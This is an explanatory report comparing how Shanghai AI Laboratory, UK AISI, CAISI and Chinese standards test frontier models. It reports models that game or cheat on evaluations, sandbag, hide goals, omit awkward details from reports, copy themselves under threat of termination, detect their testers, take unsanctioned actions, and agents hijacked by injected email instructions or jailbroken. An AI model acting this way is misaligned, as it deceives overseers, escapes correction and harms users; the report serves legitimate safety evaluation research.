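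Spotting an error on paper is easier than carrying out the procedure, so these scores do not show that a novice with a model could make a weapon. But mistakes in practical work are a major obstacle for novices, and the laboratory cites experts who expect help with troubleshooting to give novices significant uplift. It acknowledges that studies with human participants would measure this uplift more directly and describes its automated tests as a substitute, which is why it did not say definitely whether the models had crossed the yellow line.

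Unlike the CAICT benchmark that counted hazardous chemicals as a content security item, Shanghai AI Laboratory's biology and chemistry tests measured what a model knows as well as whether it refuses to answer. A model that knows a lot and usually refuses is still a risk if someone finds a way around the refusals, especially with an open-weight model that users can retrain.

The persuasion result is harder to interpret. The laboratory is mainly concerned with hidden or unfair influence that works against a person's interests, but it counts any large change of opinion as successful persuasion and manipulation. A model that used good evidence to talk someone out of a false belief about vaccines could score as badly as one that tricked them. Some models may therefore be in the yellow zone because they are good at explaining things.

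To measure deception, the laboratory tested whether models contradicted their own apparent beliefs and whether they deliberately did badly in a test. Most models stayed in the green zone, and the exceptions were reasoning models. Reasoning also improved the hacking scores, so this one technical advance seems to have raised several risks together.

The experiment under the heading "uncontrolled AI research and development" was about models that appear to accept their developer's goal while secretly pursuing another, a form of misalignment. The heading is misleading because it suggests a test of whether AI could speed up its own improvement, the trend TC260 later described in the preface to version 3.0 of its Framework. A green result is little evidence of how well or badly a model could do AI research.

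The laboratory gave no zone for collusion because its method relates a model's risk to that model's capability, while collusion depends on how several models behave together. This gap is significant because hundreds of agents acted together in the attack on Hugging Face a year later, and a zone for each agent would not have measured the danger. The laboratory did report that newer models tended to have worse safety scores on collusion, cyberattack and persuasion.

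### Version 1.5

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) updated *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* in February with tests of 13 newer models. Eight are Chinese, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and ByteDance's Doubao, and five are American, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The update covers cyberattack, persuasion, deception, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication. It adds no tests on collusion or on biology and chemistry, where the first report's verdict was least certain.

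Liu and colleagues also tested ways to reduce the risks. For cyberattack, they more than doubled the number of scenarios in PACEbench, to 32, and set up a repeated contest in which one AI attacks a system and another repairs it. The defender learns from weaknesses the attacker has found, and the contest improved the success rate of the repairs.

In the new persuasion experiments, models tried to persuade other models. Recent reasoning models were much more persuasive than earlier ones. A training method reduced the change in opinion by up to 62.36% without harming the models' general abilities. The method seems to make models harder to persuade, so it could protect an agent that negotiates with other agents, but the result does not show that it would protect people from a persuasive chatbot.

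#### Misalignment from small amounts of bad data

The main addition on deception concerns emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a small amount of flawed material becomes dishonest about unrelated subjects. Liu and colleagues found that this could happen when only 1% to 5% of the training examples were bad. Reducing the share of bad examples made the models slightly but measurably more honest.

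A developer who removes most of the bad examples may therefore still have a dishonest model. This makes the data problems in TC260's Framework more important for alignment than they first seem. Researchers do not yet know why a few bad examples have such a broad effect.

#### Agents that change after release

The update also examines what Liu and colleagues call "mis-evolution", in which an agent becomes less safe as it adds to its own memory and tools. Suppose an agent that processes expense claims keeps notes on what has worked before. Its notes show that managers approve claims faster when it leaves out awkward details, so it starts to leave them out every time, although nobody has attacked or retrained it. Another agent might pick up a tool that contains malicious code and keep using it in later tasks.

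Safety reminders and prompt instructions gave only superficial protection. The agents still reused unsafe tools at a noticeable rate, and also engaged in reward hacking, which means earning a good score without doing what the score was supposed to measure. This is a problem for any system that relies on testing before release, because an agent that passed the test may behave differently after six months of work.

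Liu and colleagues looked for a similar effect outside the laboratory. They followed agents running on OpenClaw software in Moltbook, an online community for AI agents, where they could absorb what other agents had written. The agents did not seem to become less safe, though the researchers stated this cautiously. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one community, and agents that handle money or company files may face stronger pressures.

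#### Copying under threat

The new test of self-replication gives a model limited resources and places it under a persistent threat of termination. The threat gives the model a reason to copy itself, so the test can provide evidence about what a model tends to do as well as what it can do. The researchers looked for models that spread their use of computing resources or acted to ensure their own survival, and they say some of the failures such tests can reveal are dangerous. Self-replication is the only one of the five areas for which their summary lists no mitigations.

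Seven months later, in version 3.0 of its Framework, TC260 asked for monitoring and early warning of similar behaviour. The laboratory's experiment is a step towards the research needed for such monitoring, because it lets scientists observe the behaviour repeatedly.

### How far to trust the results

The tests are most useful for comparing models. All 18 models in the first report attempted the same 40 hacking tasks under the same rules, and other laboratories can repeat much of the work with public tools. It is much harder to conclude from the scores that a model is safe to release.

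Shanghai AI Laboratory acknowledges that its practice systems are simpler and more predictable than real networks. It did not test whether models could write malware or trick employees into revealing passwords, both of which are common in real attacks. Its finding that no model could complete a chained attack is also outdated. It covered models available in July 2025, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face a year later were far more capable.

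The laboratory also chose its own thresholds. It proposed the yellow lines for cyberattack based on its results, and all the models it had tested fell on the safe side of them. A threshold set in advance, or by someone else, would be more convincing. More seriously, the first report says that no model crossed a red line, but its chapter on cyberattack says that existing tests are not realistic enough to evaluate that line properly, and calls for better simulations and expert judgement. For cyberattack at least, the claim means only that no available test could have shown a crossing.

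The laboratory ran most of the open-weight models on its own machines but could use the closed models only through the companies' online services. It therefore could not examine the closed models' inner workings for signs of deception, or easily tell whether a low score reflected a lack of ability or a filter that the company had added. It also tested models that were already available, whereas UK AISI sometimes gets access to models before release. The laboratory builds its own models too, but neither list includes any of them.

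Some of the reporting is also careless. In its conclusions on cyberattack, the first report gives DeepSeek's V3 model a success rate of 25% and R1 a rate of 7.5%, and presents this as evidence that reasoning increases risk. The table of results has V3 at 10% and R1 at 25%, which does support that claim. The mistake does not change the finding, but the tables are the more reliable source for figures.

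### One laboratory and a national agenda

Shanghai AI Laboratory has some official standing. At the 2025 conference, Huo Fupeng, who directs a centre under China's main economic planning agency, praised the 45-degree law as a leading Chinese example of thinking on advanced AI safety. He also said that several institutions had set up CnAISDA, a network that includes the laboratory, "with the support of the government". According to Concordia AI, no official had publicly confirmed this before.

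However, official praise does not make a laboratory's choices national policy, and no company has to respect its yellow lines. Concordia AI's part in the work is another reason for caution, because the group closely follows the international debate on catastrophic risks. Its influence may help explain why the seven areas look so much like the concerns of Western developers. Both technical reports are in English, which suggests foreign researchers were an important part of the intended audience.

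CAICT's November 2025 tests of coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.AI offer a partial check. AI Safety in China reports that 9.5% of the code the models produced in one set of tests could have done real harm without any changes. The models refused fewer than 40% of requests that used advanced techniques to get around their safeguards, and resisted 53.7% of requests to rewrite existing code for malicious purposes.

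CAICT mostly tested whether a model would help someone without expertise carry out a cyberattack, while Shanghai AI Laboratory tested whether a model could complete an attack. A model that agrees to every request could do badly on CAICT's test but pose little danger on the laboratory's because its attacks fail. At least two state-linked institutions therefore treat AI-assisted hacking as a danger worth measuring. Two more, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, wrote a separate paper on PACEbench with the laboratory.

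CAICT and the laboratory differ more over loss of control. CAICT ranked it as a medium to low priority, while the laboratory devoted several experiments to it. The laboratory may be ahead of official opinion here, and TC260's later interest in the subject is consistent with that. But researchers at another state institution, Fudan University in Shanghai, had already studied loss of control. Their December 2024 paper, *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, describes detailed experiments on self-replication.

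More recent Chinese results come mainly from Concordia AI, which is not a state institute. *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* explains that in 2025 the group began tracking cyber, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks in models from 15 leading developers. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reports that by May 2026 safeguards against misuse were improving, but safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August the group reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. The incidents of that summer make the trend plausible, but it does not independently confirm the laboratory's work, because Concordia AI helped write the framework.

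Shanghai AI Laboratory has released DeepSafe, a testing package with more than 25 datasets, and DeepScan, a tool for diagnosing why a model fails. These could spread its methods to other Chinese institutions more effectively than a voluntary framework. In slides on Chinese safety papers, Concordia AI also notes growing attention to power-seeking and to chemical and biological misuse, in a field that used to test mostly for toxic language, bias and content security.

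The laboratory's programme includes almost nothing on content security. The closest of its seven areas tests whether models refuse to share hazardous knowledge, which a British institute would also want to test. This does not mean that the Chinese state has lost interest in content security, because companies already have to evaluate their services under the 2023 regulation, and CAICT's benchmark covers forbidden content in detail. A research laboratory would add little by repeating those tests. The most likely explanation is a division of labour, in which regulators make companies check for forbidden output and leave a few research institutes free to study deception, self-replication and cyberattack.

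## What the British and American institutes test

In July 2025 no model could complete the chained attack in Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests, but nine months later an American model completed a much longer one in a British test. UK AISI and America's CAISI have both published a lot on cyberattacks. UK AISI mostly tracks how quickly the best models improve, while CAISI's published evaluations mostly measure how far Chinese models trail American ones.

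### A simulated attack on a company

The British test network, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 machines in four connected sections. A model starts with access to one part of the network and must complete 32 steps to take over all of it. UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each attempt may use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.

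UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports the first complete attack. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, finished 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a month later, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10. The newer version also finished 3 of 10 attempts at a second network, Cooling Tower, which the April version had never finished.

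With only ten attempts, a rise from three successes to six could be luck. The Cooling Tower result makes it more likely that the improvement is real. However, neither network has staff or software defending it, and a model loses no marks for setting off alarms. UK AISI therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended companies once someone has given it access to their networks.

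The institute measures the longer trend with shorter tasks that each test a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a website. It estimates how long each task would take a human expert, then calculates the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 that length was 16 minutes. In November 2025 the institute estimated that this length was doubling every eight months for the best models, and by February 2026 it had lowered its estimate to 4.7 months. The change raises the implied yearly growth from about 2.8-fold to almost sixfold.

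Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than even the faster trend predicted, but the test could no longer measure them properly. Only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. UK AISI also limits each task to 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable over the years. Without that limit, the models succeed so often that their time horizons cannot be calculated. The institute timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and estimated the rest. The direction of the trend seems secure, since the February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out. Its present speed is unclear.

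Some test scores may also reflect cheating. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Agents also took unsanctioned actions online in runs that month. The institute has since changed the security of its test systems. In September it found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

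### Self-replication and hidden abilities

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, summarises two years of tests on more than 30 advanced models. For self-replication, it uses 11 of the 20 tasks in RepliBench, AISI's benchmark for the separate skills involved, such as passing a bank's identity checks. The best model in early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models had success rates above 60%.

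A 60% success rate on these tasks overstates a model's chance of copying itself, because it would have to complete several steps in order without anyone noticing. If there were four steps and it had a 60% chance at each, its chance of completing all four would be about 13%. Actual success rates varied by skill, with models doing best at obtaining money and computing power, and worst at installing a copy and keeping it running. The tasks are also simplified, so UK AISI considers real-world success unlikely at present.

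The institute had seen no model try to copy itself or deliberately underperform without being prompted. It confirmed that models can underperform when told to, and tested two ways of catching them. One monitor reads the model's answers and written reasoning. The other, a deception probe, looks for signs of deliberate failure in the model's internal activity. On small models, the probe worked well at every level of difficulty, while the other monitor became less accurate as tasks got harder. Both became less accurate on a larger model carrying out a complicated task with tools. Monitors sometimes mistake honest errors for deliberate ones, and models make more honest errors on hard tasks, which matter most for dangerous capabilities.

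A model also has a reason to underperform only if it detects that it is being tested. In April 2026 AISI described an agent it had run inside a sandbox, with precautions to hide where the agent was running. The agent still identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of one of its operators and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

### Biology, chemistry and safeguards

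UK AISI has run biology studies with people, which Shanghai AI Laboratory said its automated tests could only approximate. In one, it asked non-experts to write laboratory instructions for recovering a virus, some with an advanced model and some with only the internet. Those with the model had 4.7 times the odds of writing feasible instructions. For example, if 20% of the internet-only group had succeeded, about 54% of the model group would have. Following instructions is harder than writing them, but UK AISI reports that novices with a model have also succeeded at difficult practical tasks in internal studies, whose details it has not published.

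The institute also compares models with people who hold doctorates. On questions about what had gone wrong in a biology experiment, experts scored 44% and the best models scored almost 90% higher in relative terms. Models still had difficulty designing plasmids, small rings of DNA used in genetic engineering. They could find the pieces of DNA in online databases but often put them together in the wrong order.

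To test safeguards, specialists at the institute look for universal jailbreaks, which are methods of getting a model to answer many different kinds of forbidden request. They have found one for every system they have tested, but for some models this now takes much more effort. A specialist needed 10 minutes to find a way of extracting answers on biological misuse from one model, and more than seven hours for another released six months later. The difficulty depended on how much work the company had put into its defences, and more capable models weren't generally harder to break. Most of the work on defences had gone into preventing biological misuse.

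### Persuasion

The British institute studies persuasion through large experiments with human participants. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments by researchers from UK AISI, Oxford and other universities, with an audience of almost 7,000 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a person, and then rated it again. A control group chatted about something non-political, which showed how much opinions moved without persuasion.

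The human persuaders included debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. These debaters chose the topics, were paid to prepare and could win up to £1,000.

| Persuader | Change in agreement compared with a non-political chat | AI's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Winners of an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
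| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

Coaching, which included practice against the AI that had beaten the debaters, did not significantly improve their results. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and the audience mostly could not tell them apart.

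In the last experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average gift by 21 pence compared with a non-political chat, and canvassers experienced in raising money for the charity raised it by about 7 pence. The effects faded. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither had a detectable effect on donations after about four and a half months.

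This is strong evidence about text conversations between strangers paid to take part, but weaker evidence about elections, because few voters would spend 14 minutes chatting to a campaign's chatbot. The finding about speed is still useful for safety research because it suggests that limiting how much a model writes could reduce its influence without changing its training.

### American tests of Chinese models

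CAISI's best-known evaluation compared three DeepSeek models with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks, some public and some private. NIST's September 2025 summary, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, reports that the best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark, with the largest gap in software engineering and cyber tasks. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) adds that GPT-5 mini cost 35% less on average to achieve similar results.

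The security results were more worrying. Hijacking tests measure whether an agent working for a user will follow malicious instructions it comes across, for instance in an email. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents built on the American models. In the simulation, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away passwords. When testers used a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

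UK AISI's specialists eventually break every model, whereas the American figure is only 8% because CAISI used a technique that was already widely known. CAISI's test shows whether a model resists an amateur, and UK AISI's shows how long a professional takes to break it.

Later Chinese models did better in CAISI's tests. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the best of 31 public hijacking methods never succeeded against the model. An automated system that kept improving its attacks did succeed, but it needed more attempts than against other open-weight models. GLM-5.2 also refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even with a jailbreak. However, it never refused when CAISI asked it, without stating a malicious purpose, to turn known software flaws into working attacks. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, but less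 often than other Chinese models.

The centre compares models' overall ability with a statistical method from school and university testing. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ, each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the model's chance of success is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. The chance is 50% when ability equals difficulty. CAISI (2026) converted the results to a scale on which 400 more points means ten times the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored about 800 and GPT-5.5 about 1,260, so GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time on a task where DeepSeek V4 Pro had an even chance. The centre estimated from such scores that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models. It was also cheaper than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, so the American price advantage of 2025 had mostly gone.

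The two institutes tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 together in July 2026, shortly before the company planned to release the model's weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) puts Kimi K3 well behind the leading American models. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the 32-step attack on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. In a separate test of 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, it never ran code of its choice, the most serious outcome, while the best models did so for 20 flaws on average.

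But Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack once in 10 attempts. Three months earlier, only one model had done that, and Anthropic controlled access to it. Moonshot AI would lose control over access to Kimi K3 once it released the model's weights.

### An American test of political content

CAISI also tests whether Chinese models repeat the Communist Party's claims. South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025) traces the evaluation to America's AI Action Plan, which called for tests of how closely Chinese models follow official narratives. According to iHLS, a technology news site, the DeepSeek test used 190 questions on Chinese history and politics, in English and Chinese. NIST found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading party narratives as the American models did.

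In November 2025, CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, on a larger set of questions. It measured the average share of the party's talking points that each model's answers agreed with. Kimi K2 Thinking's answers agreed with about 26% in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish and Arabic, so a test in English alone would have missed most of this agreement.

This complicates the usual contrast between the two countries' agendas, because an American government body is testing political content and Shanghai AI Laboratory is not. However, a chatbot that gives the party's version of events when asked about a banned political subject would pass a Chinese content security test and fail the American one. A company that wanted to pass both could train its model to answer differently in each language, and Kimi K2 Thinking's results show what that might look like.

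The American test has some value as safety research. People who use a model to study Chinese history need to know if its answers are unreliable, and most users would not notice if its account of events changed with the language. But the test counts only the Chinese government's claims, so an American model that repeated misleading claims from Washington would get a perfect score. The test therefore measures Chinese influence on a model and cannot show whether the model is politically neutral.

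Political content also seems to have become less important to CAISI. Its 2026 evaluations of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 report no results on party narratives, although NIST still lists "malign foreign influence" among the centre's subjects. No American developer has to pass CAISI's test, whereas China requires companies to evaluate their services for forbidden output.

### Disputes over the American results

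Chinese developers' own figures often differ from CAISI's. DeepSeek presented V4 Pro as roughly equal to American models released two months before it, whereas CAISI put the gap at eight months. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 for coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a private software test.

The centre's answer to DeepSeek is that it chose its benchmarks before seeing any results and that some of them are private. This matters because developers can pick the tests on which their models look best, and a model may have seen public questions in training. The answer is a good one on capability, but outsiders cannot check the private tests. British results support the centre on GLM-5.2's hacking skills. In UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 matches Opus 4.6 on short tasks, as it does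 in the centre's tests, and matches the older Opus 4.5 on simulated networks.

The British institute acknowledges that its method probably underestimates open-weight models slightly, because it made no special effort to get their best performance. The token limit may have a similar effect, because a model that writes at length before acting will use up its allowance sooner, even if it would have succeeded with more tokens.

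A more serious problem affects the jailbreak and hijacking results. Like Shanghai AI Laboratory, CAISI runs the Chinese open-weight models on its own servers but reaches closed American ones through online services that can include extra filters. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* notes that the 2025 evaluation used DeepSeek's downloaded weights rather than the company's own service. The comparison may be partly between a model alone and a model with added filters. CAISI acknowledges in its report on GLM-5.2 that testing through the Chinese companies' services might give different results, especially for security and safeguards.

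CAISI's choice is reasonable for testing what happens when an American business downloads a Chinese model and runs it without protection. A comparison with gpt-oss, an open-weight American model, would be a fairer way to judge which country's developers take safety more seriously.

The American government has also given Chinese developers an obvious reason to doubt the centre's neutrality. In the announcement of the DeepSeek results, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that American AI "dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". The centre's mandate also includes promoting American dominance of technical standards. Its later reports are more measured, and GLM-5.2's good results on hijacking tests suggest that the centre is willing to publish findings that favour a Chinese company.

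### The three programmes side by side

| Risk | UK AISI | CAISI | Shanghai AI Laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Short tasks and simulated networks | Hacking competitions and known software flaws; simulated network with UK AISI | Hacking competitions and practice systems |
| Biology and chemistry | Knowledge, laboratory advice and studies of novices | Willingness to answer sensitive biology questions | Knowledge, finding errors and willingness to answer |
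| Jailbreaks and hijacking | Expert attacks; a public competition to attack agents | Public jailbreaks; public and automated hijacking attacks | Refusal of hazardous requests |
| Persuasion | Effect on people's opinions and donations | Not in its reports on Chinese models | Effect on people's and other models' opinions |
| Self-replication | Separate skills needed for it | Not in its reports on Chinese models | Making a working copy, including under threat |
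| Deception and sandbagging | Detection methods; tests for sabotage | Not in its reports on Chinese models | Dishonesty, underperformance and hidden goals |
| Collusion between agents | No separate test among its listed posts | Not in its reports on Chinese models | Cooperation in fraud |
| Party narratives | No separate test among its listed posts | Agreement with Chinese official claims | Not among its seven risk areas |

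All three programmes cover cyberattacks and biology. The British institute has more in common with the Shanghai laboratory than with its American partner, CAISI, on persuasion, self-replication and deception. This difference fits CAISI's focus on demonstrable risks. CAISI studies cheating by agents during tests, but its reports on Chinese models don't examine whether a model hides its abilities.

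CAISI and the Shanghai laboratory both use the British institute's Inspect software and have run the CyBench hacking tasks. The Shanghai laboratory reported that DeepSeek-R1 solved 25% of the tasks, while CAISI reported 16.7% for the original R1 and 35.5% for the updated version, R1-0528. Each institution decides how many attempts a model gets, how long it may work and which tools it can use, and these choices can easily change a score by several points.

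This makes the thresholds hard to transfer. The Shanghai laboratory sets its yellow line for help with cyberattacks at 40% of the CyBench tasks, and no model crossed it in the laboratory's 2025 tests. By CAISI's scores, GPT-5 (73.5%), Opus 4 and gpt-oss would all have crossed that line, while DeepSeek V3.1 and Kimi K2 Thinking scored exactly 40%. Some of the difference comes from newer models and some probably from the testing method. A regulator who used the Shanghai threshold with a different testing method could restrict models that the laboratory would have placed in its green zone.

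These British and American publications contain no equivalent of the yellow line. UK AISI usually compares models with human experts, and CAISI compares Chinese models with American ones. CAISI's comparison does not establish whether a model is safe to release, because a Chinese model eight months behind the best American model could still be dangerous, and one that had caught up could be harmless.

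In biology the three sets of results are even harder to combine. British and Chinese testers both found that models can beat human experts at spotting mistakes in laboratory work, which makes that finding more credible, but they used different questions. CAISI's biology test records whether a model answers and in how much detail, but not whether the answer is correct. A model that confidently gave useless instructions would therefore look more dangerous on CAISI's test than on the British or Chinese tests of knowledge.

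Even close partners report slightly different scores for the same model. CAISI's report of 8 July 2026 scores GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on the test of Chrome flaws, and its joint report with UK AISI two weeks later puts it at 24%. Differences of a few points between results from London and Shanghai are therefore not worth interpreting unless both institutes tested the same model with the same tools and limits.

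## What developers must test before release

When a government makes a test a condition of launch, a company has less choice than a state institute, which can decide which models to test and whether to publish the results. The company has to prepare the test, train its model until it passes and repeat the work after major updates. Such rules create steady demand for some kinds of safety research, but they can also delay products. According to Outlook India, Chinese companies delayed chatbots for months in 2023 while the Cyberspace Administration finished its regulation on generative AI, then released several major ones after it took effect in August.

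Release rules are weaker evidence of what scientists would choose to study on their own. A company that needs to pass a test will look for the cheapest method that works, and has little commercial reason to investigate dangers the test doesn't cover.

### How a chatbot reaches the Chinese public

The 2023 regulation requires a security assessment but does not explain in detail how to do one. TC260 filled this gap in early 2024 with a technical document, which SESEC describes as setting a clear standard for the assessment. A fuller national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect in November 2025. It mainly covers public services that can shape opinion or mobilise people, and the process runs roughly as follows:

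1. The company samples each source of training data before collecting from it. If more than 5% of the material is illegal or "unhealthy", the company must not use that source. It samples again after collection, then filters everything it has kept.
2. During training, the company treats the safety of the model's output as one of the main measures of quality. It also checks the model for backdoors.
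3. The company builds a library of forbidden keywords and several banks of test questions. It uses them to assess the data and the model, and separately checks the service's protections, such as its complaints channel.
4. The company files the service with the Cyberspace Administration. It cannot legally launch the service until it has done so.
5. After launch, the company monitors what users type, suspends service to people who repeatedly enter forbidden material, and reassesses the model after important updates.

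The standard, GB/T 45654, is formally a recommendation, as the "T" in its number indicates, but a company that wants the regulator to accept its filing still has good reason to follow it. *Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre that translates Chinese policy documents, questions how far companies will follow such standards while rushing to release new models.

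The system also has a large gap in coverage. According to AI Safety in China, Chinese legal and industry experts explained in *Science* that their country's rules apply to providers of AI services and exempt scientific research and the open-sourcing of models. A company that only posts a model's parameters for download may therefore avoid these tests. The experts noted that misuse of open models could pose "extreme risks" and suggested more caution with the most advanced ones. Two of them, Zhang Linghan and DeepSeek's Wu Shaoqing, are also among the standard's main drafters.

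### The 31 risks and the pass marks

The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. The table gives the minimum number of questions about each risk in the main test.

| Group | Number of risks | Examples | Minimum questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of socialist core values | 8 | Subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography, harmful falsehoods | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, gender, age, health | 50 |
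| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property, revealing trade secrets | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Harm to health, defamation, loss of privacy | 20 |
| Failings in sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless answers in medicine or finance | 20 |

These minimums add up to 1,130 questions, of which 850 concern the first two groups. The whole bank must contain at least 2,000, so companies decide what the other 870 are about.

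None of the 31 entries mentions biological weapons, cyberattacks or models that deceive their operators. A request for a nerve gas recipe would presumably count as terrorism, harm to health or other illegal content. But a company could fill the question bank without asking about chemistry or pathogens, because 50 questions on promoting terrorism could all be about propaganda.

Assessors use the main bank and two smaller ones for three tests:

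| Test | Size of the bank | Questions sampled | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of generated content | At least 2,000 | At least 1,000 for checking by hand and 1,000 for checking by software | At least 90% of answers free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | At least 500 | At least 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | At least 500 | At least 300 | No more than 5% refused |

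The 90% mark appears in the main text of the standard. The bank sizes and both refusal rates come from an appendix of reference methods, so they have less formal weight. Companies should update the question banks at least monthly, keep at least 10,000 forbidden keywords, and update the keyword list weekly.

If a tester asks a model to write a leaflet urging people in Tibet to break away from China, the model must refuse, because inciting separatism is one of the 31 risks. But it must answer if the tester asks which languages people in Tibet speak, because the bank of permitted questions has to cover China's ethnic groups, culture and geography, among other subjects.

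A crude filter that blocked every message containing the word "Tibet" would correctly block the first question but wrongly block the second. The permitted questions cover 13 subjects, so an evenly spread sample of 300 would include about 23 on ethnicity. A model that refused all of those would have a refusal rate of nearly 8% and fail. This test is needed because a model that refused everything could do very well on the other two.

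The standard defines model-generated content as the model's direct output, before any further processing, so a company cannot reach 90% on the content test simply by adding software that deletes bad answers. It has to change the model itself. The Chinese system therefore creates demand for cleaner training data, training that changes a model's answers, and better ways to tell a forbidden question from a permitted one on the same subject. It also creates some demand for research on backdoors, though assessors check only whether the company has a method for finding them and has kept records.

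### Trials of approved chatbots

In mid-2025 Alex Colville of the China Media Project, a research group, tested Zhipu AI's GLM-4.5, Alibaba's Qwen3 and DeepSeek's R1. Each model's developer had helped write the standard or signed a Chinese industry pledge on AI safety. He asked the models in English to recommend exchange programmes for preserving the culture of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in north-western China. One of the main bodies behind the standard helped write a set of sample questions, sold as a supplement to it, that lists Uyghur cultural preservation under "undermining national unity".

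The Zhipu and DeepSeek models named no programmes and gave stock statements that the government was working hard to preserve the traditional culture of every ethnic group. Qwen3 recommended some programmes but also praised the government's work and promoted government-sponsored schemes. When Colville asked Zhipu's model a sample-set question about Taiwan's democratisation, it replied that no such process existed.

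These answers suggest that a model could pass all three tests by giving stock official statements that tell the user nothing. Such a statement is not a refusal, and a Chinese assessor would be unlikely to find any of the 31 risks in it. Companies therefore have a reason to train models to change the subject politely.

The trials were small. Colville reported answers to only two questions and did not compare the models with American ones. He reached DeepSeek's model through an outside provider, which suggests that the model's behaviour came from training rather than a filter on DeepSeek's website. CAISI's larger test of Kimi K2 Thinking found far more agreement with the party's claims in Chinese than in English, so a trial in English may understate the effect.

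Colville used the trials to argue against Western researchers who believe Chinese and Western views of AI safety are converging. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed the pledge on AI safety. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment saw this as a sign that Chinese and Western developers agreed on safeguards against catastrophic risks. Ten of the 17 also contributed to the standard, and Colville concluded that these companies probably understand "AI safety" as the party does, with political security first. He added that helping an authoritarian government shape public opinion is one of the dangers Western safety researchers warn about.

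Colville is right about the tests that companies legally need to pass. However, the standard is weaker evidence of what its drafters think safety means, because the same institution can work on both content and other risks. Fudan University, for example, helped to draft the standard, and its researchers also ran the self-replication experiments of December 2024. The list also isn't entirely political, since it includes discrimination, defamation and privacy, which Western regulators deal with too. The difference in legal force supports Colville more strongly. A company can launch its chatbot without keeping a voluntary pledge but not without completing the filing, so a company short of safety staff will probably assign them to content.

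### From what models say to what agents do

More recent Chinese documents deal increasingly with actions. In September 2025, TC260 still divided AI emergencies into content security, data security and cyberattacks. AI Safety in China notes that TC260's guidelines for responding to them did not mention loss of control.

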